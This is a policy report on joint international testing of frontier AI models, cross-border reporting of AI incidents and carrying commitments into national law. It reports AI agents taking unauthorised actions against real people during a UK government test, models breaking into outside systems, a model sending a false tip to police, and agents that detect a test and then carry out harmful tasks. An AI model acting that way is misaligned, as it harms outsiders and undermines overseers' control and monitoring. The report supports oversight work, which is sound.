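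*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise, in which three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore got a score of 89.9 per cent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, so test software had caused more than six points of the apparent difference.

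The institutes' reading scores also differed, at 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. This time they differed because the US team had deliberately written more detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others kept their instructions basic. Both approaches are legitimate, but they measure different things. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker would also put effort into the instructions.

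The second exercise tested whether two models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were at most about 10 to 15 per cent below English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

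Translation changed some tests. One prompt used the word "forge" for handwriting in English, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". Another prompt treated a poem by T. S. Eliot as copyrighted, although the copyright had expired in Canada, whose institute was scoring the Cantonese answers. Scorers also disagreed about what counted as a failure. When a model accidentally repeated a password from the prompt, the Chinese-language scorer counted it as a successful attack, but the English-language scorer did not.

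The AI judge was less reliable than the headline figures suggest. It disagreed with human scorers most often in Japanese, at a rate of 18.9 per cent. Human scorers found 111 of 800 Japanese responses to one set of prompts unacceptable, but the judge passed 59 of those 111 (53 per cent). It often missed responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. An overall agreement rate can hide these errors because most responses are harmless and easy to score.

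The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller one on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, if it could not operate its tools, so not every failure means that the agent did harm. The AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, which was more than in the second exercise. South Korea and Singapore have also tested agents for data leaks in a separate exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

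In the hacking tests, the institutes varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or changing the instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, worsened Model E's results but not Model F's, although the closing summary by Seah and colleagues swaps the two names. Doubling the limit on the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

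Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' ability. In one challenge, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of faulty software or missing files appeared in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. Luck also affected the results. In the easier set of 79 challenges, Model E had mixed results on 39 and Model F on 45, so a single run could have succeeded or failed on about half the challenges. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in the exercises that ran each task once.

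The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises. However, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it at the Network's July 2025 meeting, and the hacking tests used software that the US institute had written.

### Running a joint test

Suppose institutes A and B want to know whether a new model can break into hospital booking systems. They first choose the risk to test and the decision that will depend on the result. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start by asking which results would change the next step. In this example, the two governments agree to warn hospitals if the model succeeds in more than 40 per cent of attempts.

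Next they fix the task and write down the model version, instructions, tools, token limit, temperature, scoring rule and number of attempts before either sees a result, so that nobody can adjust the rules to get a preferred answer. A person should also solve the task once in the test environment to confirm that it is possible. This would probably have caught the wrong file name.

The institutes then run the test separately and keep complete logs. Each makes 100 attempts. A records 30 successes and B records 42.

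To compare the results, they need to know how much of the 12-point gap could be chance. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.067

or about 6.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 6.7, which runs from about −1 to 25 points. It includes zero, so the results do not establish a difference. They do not establish that the institutes agree either, because a true gap of 20 points would also fit the data.

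More attempts would narrow the interval. The next table assumes that the success rates stay at 30 and 42 per cent.

| Attempts by each institute | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | −1 to 25 |
| 250 | 4.3 | 4 to 20 |
| 400 | 3.4 | 5 to 19 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 8 to 16 |

Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the error. If the true gap is 12 points, a test with 100 attempts on each side of the comparison has only about a 43 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with about 80 per cent for 250. Institutes should calculate this before they start, since the planned test may be too small to be worth running.

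More attempts cannot explain a gap, however. If B discovers that it accidentally allowed the agent more tokens, a larger test would only make both institutes more certain of a difference that B's mistake had created. To find the cause, each institute can repeat the test with the other's settings. With 400 attempts per cell, they might get these success rates:

| | A's settings | B's settings |
|---|---|---|
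| **A runs the test** | 30% | 41% |
| **B runs the test** | 31% | 42% |

The result depends on the settings and hardly at all on the institute, so the settings explain the gap. If A still got 30 per cent with B's settings, the institutes would have to look for a difference they had not recorded, such as the version of the model.

The original 100 attempts also leave it unclear whether to warn the hospitals. A's interval for the success rate is 21 to 39 per cent, which is below the 40 per cent trigger, while B's is 32 to 52 per cent. If A and B had used the same settings, they could combine their results into 72 successes in 200 attempts, or 36 per cent, but the interval of 29 to 43 per cent would still include the trigger. The governments should therefore agree in advance what to do in such cases. Warning the hospitals anyway seems sensible, because an unnecessary warning does much less harm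 than a successful attack.

All these attempts concern a single task. If success rates vary between booking systems with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, testing ten systems estimates the average for all such systems with a standard error of about 30 ÷ √10 ≈ 9.5 points, however many times the institutes repeat each test. To support a general claim about hospitals, the institutes would learn more by testing more systems than by repeating tests on the same ones.

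Finally, they publish the settings, both scores, the intervals and any faults they found, even if the result is inconclusive. They share the working attack only with the people who can fix the booking systems.

### Access, secrecy and sound results

The exercises relied mostly on models that anyone can download, so every institute could run the same model without asking permission. But the most capable models are usually closed. A developer can decline to give an institute early access, as Anthropic did with the UK in September, or give two institutes different versions. The EU's legal power to demand access does not give the other nine members a right to see the model or the results. Members of the Network promised to share results from their own national tests only "as appropriate".

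Deciding how much to publish is a harder problem. A full account of how an agent broke into a system would let other evaluators check the result, but it would also let criminals copy the attack. If test questions are published, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and a good score then means little. The second exercise's prompts are already public. According to UK AISI's account of the July meeting, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, except for material such as biological, chemical or cyber test data and new jailbreaks. Institutes could share that material through a secure channel and publish only the methods and overall scores. Countries outside the channel would have to trust the published results, which is easier if at least two institutes from governments with different interests have repeated the test.

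Access does not guarantee a sound result either. In the hacking exercise, the institutes had complete access to the open models but still had to deal with faulty files, unsuitable settings and unreliable AI judges. In the fraud tests, some agents identified the test as a simulation, and at least one carried out a harmful task while recommending ethical behaviour in real life. It is hard to know whether such an agent would do the same with real victims. A regulator willing to accept another country's test should therefore ask for the logs and error rates, as well as confirmation that the evaluators had access.

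### What rivals can safely study together

Cooperation is hardest between governments that fear each other's models, and some safety research could help a rival build more dangerous models. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival a chance to cause harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

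Verification methods and test protocols both make sense as starting points for joint work. A country gains little from inventing a verification method alone, because its rival has to trust the method too. A protocol can specify how to run a test, how many attempts to make and how to report uncertainty without revealing any dangerous content. In the hospital example, American and Chinese scientists could agree on the calculation without showing each other any attacks.

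Joint tests of dangerous abilities are riskier. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains expert knowledge of what useful help looks like, and the results reveal how capable each side's models are. Even verification research has some risk, since people who understand a monitoring system in detail can evade it more easily. Rivals could begin by agreeing on a protocol and each running it on a harmless task with the same open model. They would learn whether their measurements match before either has to reveal anything about its own best models.

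## Sharing reports of serious incidents across borders

Joint tests can find only the failures that evaluators look for. Other failures appear after release, and in 2026 several happened during the tests. A government can warn other countries in time only if it recognises the incident as serious, knows whom to contact, and trusts the other governments not to publish the details.

| A reporting system needs | Because | What exists for frontier AI |
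|---|---|---|
| A common definition | Otherwise nobody can compare or add up reports | One in three US states, another in the EU |
| A severity scale | Officials must know what to read first | No agreed scale |
| A deadline | A late warning helps nobody | From 24 hours to 15 days |
| A named contact in each country | Nobody should have to look for a phone number in a crisis | New York makes each large developer name three contacts, but governments have no such list for each other |
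| Confidentiality rules | A report can describe a weakness that nobody has fixed | State exemptions from public-records laws |
| A duty to respond | A report that sits in an inbox protects nobody | State officials must review developers' reports, but need not warn anyone |

The severity scale could be very simple:

| Level | Event | Notice to affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near miss, with no effect on outsiders | Monthly summary |
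| 2 | A model acts against real outsiders without serious harm | 72 hours |
| 3 | Serious harm | 24 hours |
| 4 | Serious harm that is continuing or could spread | At once, by phone |

### Definitions and deadlines

In the EU, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Developers have this duty even if they don't sign the code, which is voluntary. The code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm.

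The American state laws cover only a "critical safety incident", which California, New York and Illinois define in the same way. It means any of these:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
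- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

The table compares the EU code with AGORA's copy of the California statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

| Event | EU code | California | New York and Illinois |
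|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets the state definition | 72 hours, if it meets the state definition |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days | As above | As above |
| Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | As above | As above |
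| Model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | No separate period | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate period | 24 hours | 24 hours |

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is shorter than most of the European periods, but the EU's rules appear to cover some incidents that the states' rules do not. If a model broke into a company and copied a million medical records without hurting anyone, the developer would have five days to tell the EU's AI Office and would probably never have to tell the states. A framework that harmonised only the deadlines would leave this difference in place.

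None of these rules requires a separate report of a near miss. The EU code defines the term but includes data on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident. Engineers would often learn as much from a near miss as from a serious incident, and near misses are easier to discuss because nobody has been hurt.

The periods also start at different times. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. New York's and Illinois's can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The European period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

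Other laws may apply at the same time. The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data, and China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The UK has no reporting duty specific to frontier developers. If the US federal testing framework contains one, the government has not published it.

### What the OECD can and cannot detect

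The OECD has tried to supply a shared definition and reporting form. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The OECD's list of harms is close to the EU's and much broader than the American one.

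The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, who suffered harm and which system was involved. Two regulators that used the form could compare their files. Someone still has to know about an incident and be willing to fill in the form. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align incident reporting under the AI Act with the OECD framework "wherever possible". The guidance does not cover the separate reporting duty for frontier models.

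The OECD's other tool, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collects incidents from news reports. It doesn't need developers' cooperation, so it can include incidents that a company would prefer not to disclose, as long as journalists have reported them. It cannot capture confidential reports to regulators or failures inside laboratories, and it will probably miss more incidents in countries with few technology reporters.

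The monitor's totals are also easy to misread. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses its data to show that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. AI probably caused more harm in 2024, but many more people were using it and many more journalists were writing about it. The totals can't separate these causes, and most of the incidents don't involve frontier models.

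### One incident, six deadlines

Suppose a developer in California discovers at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent running on its frontier model has escaped its control. The agent has permanently destroyed the records of a hospital group in Spain and Kenya. One patient has died and others are in immediate danger. The developer knows straight away that its model is responsible. It has signed the EU code, and the model is also available in New York and Illinois. The table uses calendar days and assumes that the developer resolves the incident on 19 April.

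| Due | Recipient | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | A suitable police or public safety authority | The incident; the state laws give no further list |
| 3 March | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, the developer's response, and advice to the authorities |
| 4 March, 09:00 | New York's AI office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Date, why the event qualifies, and a short description; New York's form also asks whether internal use was involved |
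| 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same four items as New York |
| 31 March | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | An update, due within four weeks of the first report |
| 18 June | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Final report with the root cause and any related pattern of near misses |

The two-day European deadline applies because the agent irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If it had disrupted the hospitals only briefly, the developer would have had ten days to report the death and five to report the breach. If the developer is still missing information on 3 March, it can say so and add it later.

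By 17 March the developer has met every initial deadline, but Kenya may still have heard nothing. The developer could decide that the Kenyan police are the right authority for the 24-hour warning, but it could call an American agency instead. Britain, Japan, India and every other country outside the EU where people use the model are in the same position. The United States could warn China through their new incident channel. The Paris Declaration includes a promise of early warnings, but neither Spain nor Kenya is on its November list of signatories.

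American state officials have little authority to fill the gap. California and Illinois let them forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but do not mention foreign governments. New York allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities", which could arguably include a foreign ministry. Of the three laws, New York's has the best wording for a cross-border system, though the office may choose not to share reports abroad.

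Without a warning, Kenyan officials might first learn of the incident from California's annual summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary, so this incident would appear a year later. The law requires the state to anonymise and aggregate the information, so the officials might not realise that the incident involved Kenyan hospitals.

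Most of this would be fixed if an extra rule required any authority that receives a report to notify the named contact in each affected country within 24 hours. Under that rule, the AI Office would have to warn Kenya by 4 March, even if the developer had called only American police. The warning would need to include only the name of the model, the type of target and the recommended precaution, which would be enough for other hospitals to protect themselves.

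### How the 2026 incidents would have fared

| Incident | Discovery | Who heard, and when | Likely duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face, July | OpenAI identified its models by 21 July | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | EU code, within five days |
| Agents act outside a UK government test, 25–28 July | 28 July | British authorities the same day; GitHub before publication | None for the tester |
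| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system, January | August | Those affected, after discovery | EU code, if the breach was serious |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, July | About two months later | The police, after discovery | None apparent |

According to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the victim in the first case reported the breach five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. The EU's five-day period would have started when OpenAI first had good reason to suspect its models, which may have been before its announcement. The state definitions fit the case poorly because nobody is known to have died or been injured.

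The British case shows how much a good response can depend on the organisation involved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test at the institute. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Staff noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

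Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the software platform where the agents had been active, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. The account cites no legal duty to do any of this and mentions no foreign government. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that other organisations may lack comparable monitoring and procedures for notifying outsiders.

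Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have had to report the British incident to the American states either. The states' definition covers deception of the developer, but the agents mainly deceived outsiders, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In the EU, most of the agents' failed attempts would probably count as near misses. An event that AISI called possible, sustained and new could therefore fall outside every duty in the deadlines table.

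Faster reporting wouldn't have helped the Philadelphia police, who marked a false tip from Anthropic's Claude as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Even a one-hour reporting deadline doesn't limit how long detection takes if it starts only when the developer notices the incident. Developers also need a time limit for checking the logs of agents with internet access, such as seven days after each run.

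Log checks can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three intrusions on 30 July. The automated search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing files for the outside evaluator METR. Those transcripts contained the January intrusion, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A log-checking duty should include occasional outside searches.

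All four cases would reach at least level 2 on the simple scale, because in each one a model acted against real outsiders. The law should require reporting at that level, since it includes the warnings most likely to come before a death.

### Borrowing from nuclear safety, health and cybersecurity

| Mechanism | Nuclear accidents | International Health Regulations | Computer emergency response teams |
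|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radiation that may cross a border and endanger people | An event that may become an international health emergency | A new attack or software weakness |
| Who notifies | The country where it happened | The country where it happened | Whichever team or company finds it |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after an assessment, which may take up to 48 hours | Usually set by agreement and urgency |
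| First recipient | Affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency | World Health Organization | Other teams and the company that can fix the problem |

Governments agreed on the rules for reporting nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation before the Soviet Union announced the accident. A country harmed by an AI agent may notice the damage but be unable to tell which model caused it, so an AI agreement can rely less on neighbours to expose a government that fails to report an incident. Nuclear regulators also share a severity scale, so officials can understand how serious an event is without first debating terms.

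The International Health Regulations offer the best model for deciding when to notify. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the World Health Organization. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. If an international AI body had this power, hospitals in Kenya could report an attack themselves, and the body could ask the US government about it.

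Experience with the health rules also shows why governments hesitate to report incidents. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and many countries responded with travel bans. Similarly, if a government reported a fault in its leading developer's model, other countries might block the model. An AI agreement could require any country that does this to publish its reason and set an early review date.

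Computer emergency response teams work faster because engineers contact each other directly. Many label information by how widely the recipient may share it, and they normally tell the company responsible for a product before publishing a weakness in it. Most of the 2026 cases involved unauthorised access to computers, so these teams are the natural first contacts. They already exist in many countries that have no arrangements for reporting AI incidents. But a cybersecurity team would need help with an incident in which someone used a model to help make a pathogen.

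### Agreeing on the response in advance

A warning is of limited use if its recipients have never discussed how to respond. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would respond to them together. Each participant pays for its own preparation while everyone shares the benefits, so they all prepare too little.

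The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts, and only the participants and the authority would see the sensitive parts.

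In the hospital example, the developer might plan to delete the agent's files immediately, while Spanish police might plan to copy them as evidence. A cloud company might wait for a court order before shutting anything down. Each plan is reasonable, but together they could destroy the evidence and leave the agent running. It would be much better to discover this in a practice exercise than during a real incident.

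Mengesha supports the case with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contribute less to preventing a disaster when they don't know the threshold that would cause it. The experiments are only partly relevant, because filing plans would show participants how others intend to act but not how dangerous a model is. The registry is also untested, and organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out.

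Mengesha acknowledges that risk and suggests that governments consider the quality of companies' plans when deciding whether to award contracts or ease regulation. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. The bond would need a clear trigger, or the parties would argue during the crisis about whether the company had broken its promise. A first version needs only a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Two friendly governments could run one without waiting for a global agreement, then add other governments that use compatible procedures.

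### Silence, duplicates, leaks and lawsuits

Developers may fail to report because they missed an incident or because they hoped nobody else would notice. Reports from victims and employees provide a check. The three state laws let members of the public file reports, and the EU code asks developers to look through police reports, news, social media and incident databases. Officials can also use two independent lists to estimate how much they are missing. If developers report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

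40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain unknown. This estimate is probably too low, because prominent incidents seem more likely to appear on both lists. Even so, it would show whether the number of missing incidents is closer to 5 or 50.

That calculation works only if officials can recognise duplicates. The hospital incident alone would produce several official reports, as well as news stories and database entries. Details can differ even for a well-documented event. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* gives 26 July as the start of the unauthorised actions in the British tests, while AISI gives 25 July. The first authority to receive a report could assign a number that every later report of the same incident would use. Governments could then accept one shared form and add their own questions at the end.

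Leaks are harder to prevent once a report crosses a border. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, even after its office forwards them to another government body, but this exemption cannot override a foreign country's disclosure law. Governments should therefore agree on confidentiality rules before they exchange reports. They could send a short warning to every contact and restrict the technical details to people who can fix the problem. Once the problem is fixed, they should publish a summary, because permanent secrecy would also protect developers from criticism.

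Fear of liability gives companies a reason to delay reports or say as little as possible in them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. The worry is reasonable, since Lowenstein Sandler notes that American computer crime law may be relevant to the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Governments could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence of fault, but still let victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Companies that report promptly could receive lower fines, but those that hide an incident should receive no such protection.

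## Carrying international commitments into national law

Most promises that governments make to each other about AI, like legal protection for companies that report incidents, can be relied on only if they are in national law. The table shows six routes from an international text to national law. Half of the examples come from outside AI because governments have barely used the routes they illustrate for frontier models.

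| Route | How the text takes legal effect | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification, then legislation | A statute turns the government's duties into duties for companies and people | Biological Weapons Convention in the United States |
| Reference to a technical standard | A law gives companies a benefit for meeting the standard, or requires them to meet it | EU harmonised standards |
| Code of practice | A regulator accepts the code as a way to show compliance | EU code for general-purpose models |
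| Equivalence clause | Compliance with one law counts as compliance with another | California's SB 53, for federal rules on incident reports |
| Mutual recognition | One authority accepts another's tests or audits | OECD system for chemical safety data |
| Conditional market access | Imports depend on the exporting country's rules | US restrictions on shrimp, to protect sea turtles |

### Ratification and legislation

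To carry out a treaty on frontier AI, each government would need a statute that names a regulator, sets penalties and defines developers' obligations. Passing such a statute can take many years. The Biological Weapons Convention requires every party to prohibit these weapons on its territory. The United States ratified it in 1975, but Congress did not pass a criminal law to implement it until 1990.

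The EU, by contrast, adopted its AI Act almost two years before it ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026, so much of the necessary law was already in place. Britain also normally passes any legislation it needs before it ratifies a treaty. Legislating first makes a government slower to join but avoids a gap like the American one. A frontier AI treaty could require each government to submit its implementing law along with its ratification.

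### Technical standards

Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private bodies made up of national delegations with equal votes. Their standards are voluntary, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that they can become binding when a law refers to them.

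The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how the EU gives technical standards legal effect. The Commission asks European standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that covers a legal requirement. It reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirement, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove that it doesn't. CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full, so an international text can gain this status without a vote in any parliament.

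ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. The European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish their AI standards by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed ones.

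Those standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software. The AI Act also provides for standards on the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. But MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed them to try out the code of practice first. The delay is reasonable because ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, and a five-year-old test for frontier models would be nearly useless.

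California relies on standards less directly. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (quoted from AGORA's copy). The law does not require the company to follow any particular standard, but a company that promises in its framework to follow an ISO standard and then doesn't could face a fine. Supporters of a new standard could therefore start to give it force in California by persuading a few large developers to cite it.

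A law that refers to a standard should specify which edition it means. A fixed edition goes out of date, while "the latest edition" lets a private committee change the law. The EU avoids both problems by reviewing each standard before listing it, but this adds delay.

Access to standards is also a problem. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so people may have to pay to read a document that determines whether a company has complied with the law. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The drafting remains fairly closed. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about the committee that writes the AI standards. The Commission will not share the committee's minutes with the general public, citing copyright and data protection. This lack of openness would be a serious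 weakness if a similar committee ever decided how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable.

### How trade law favours international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade can give a voluntary standard some legal weight even in a country that has never adopted it. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, a rule that serves a purpose such as safety and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

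Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU in 2002. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifying word. The WTO's judges ruled in Peru's favor.

The rule's implications for AI are less clear. The agreement covers goods, and a developer that sells access to a model over the internet is probably selling a service. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a debate over how far trade law applies to AI. But if the rule did apply, a government that required stricter tests than an ISO standard might have to justify them. Drafters of an international standard for frontier models should therefore assume that someone may cite it in a trade dispute to challenge a stricter national law.

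### The EU code and California's equivalence clause

A developer can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This is weaker than meeting a harmonised standard, because signatories get no presumption of conformity. Developers that don't sign may use "alternative adequate means", according to the text of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, would have to do this.

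The code is probably the quickest way to get an international agreement into EU practice. Under Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, officials are supposed to encourage codes "taking into account international approaches". If the Paris coalition agreed on a standard format for test results, the next revision of the code could include it without new legislation. Companies also had a reason to cooperate, because *Article 56* would have let the Commission impose common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

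California's SB 53 has a different device, a clause that lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule instead. Counsel Stack's copy of the section sets out the procedure:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
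2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal rule.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates Californian law.
4. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

The drafting is good, particularly the last two steps, because a developer can't use a weak or abandoned federal rule to escape state law. The state has little to designate for now because the federal testing framework is unpublished.

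A small amendment could extend the clause to foreign and international rules. The EU's incident rules would be an obvious candidate. They cover more kinds of harm than California's, but they might not qualify because they lack its 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives at risk. California could recognise the EU rules for some incidents and keep its own for the rest. It should also require the developer to send it a copy of each report, because the present clause allows a federal rule under which California receives none.

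### Mutual recognition

The OECD's system for chemical safety data, adopted in 1981 as a binding Decision, shows how one country can accept another's tests. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's agreed test methods and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept its data. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, have also joined.

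Under this system, governments accept only the data. Each still decides whether to allow the chemical, so a strict country and a lenient one can use the same study. This would suit frontier AI, where governments disagree more about acceptable risk than about how to count successful attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly calls for common standards to make audits interoperable across jurisdictions.

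AI lacks most of what makes the system work for chemicals. Most of the dangerous abilities an AI model might have lack agreed test methods, and nobody inspects AI testing laboratories on behalf of foreign governments. A developer can also update a model or remove a safeguard after the test, whereas a chemical stays the same. An agreement on AI tests would therefore need to specify how long a result remains valid and which changes require a new test.

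### One report in three places

Suppose an outside laboratory tests a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by a developer with $5 billion in revenue. The laboratory's report covers help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer wants to use the report in the EU, in California and in a country that has no testing institute.

The EU code of practice requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes the first three in some form but not manipulation. Neither jurisdiction would accept the laboratory's report as a complete filing.

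| Part of the evidence | EU | California | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and training compute | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse, if the same version is on sale there |
| Results on cyberattacks and biological weapons | Reuse | Reuse in a public summary | Reuse, with spot checks in local languages |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control | Add | Add, using the same tests as in the EU | Reuse once the developer has added them |
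| Harmful manipulation | Add | Not required | Reuse in part; repeat in local languages |
| Judgement on whether the risk is acceptable | Justify to the AI Office | Apply the developer's own framework | The government decides |
| Logs and details of attacks | AI Office can demand them | Developer may redact them from public documents | Leave them with the laboratory |

Most of the time saved comes from sharing the tests. If all the tests together take 1,000 hours and each jurisdiction's own analysis and paperwork take 100, doing everything separately for three jurisdictions takes 3,300 hours. Sharing the tests reduces this to 1,300. A common form would save much less time, although companies tend to complain about the forms.

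California's redaction rules make sharing evidence with foreign regulators a little easier. A developer that removes something from a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. A foreign regulator can therefore see that more evidence exists and ask for it.

The third country has fewer legal powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. None of those outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Such a country could ask for the laboratory's report, but the developer could refuse.

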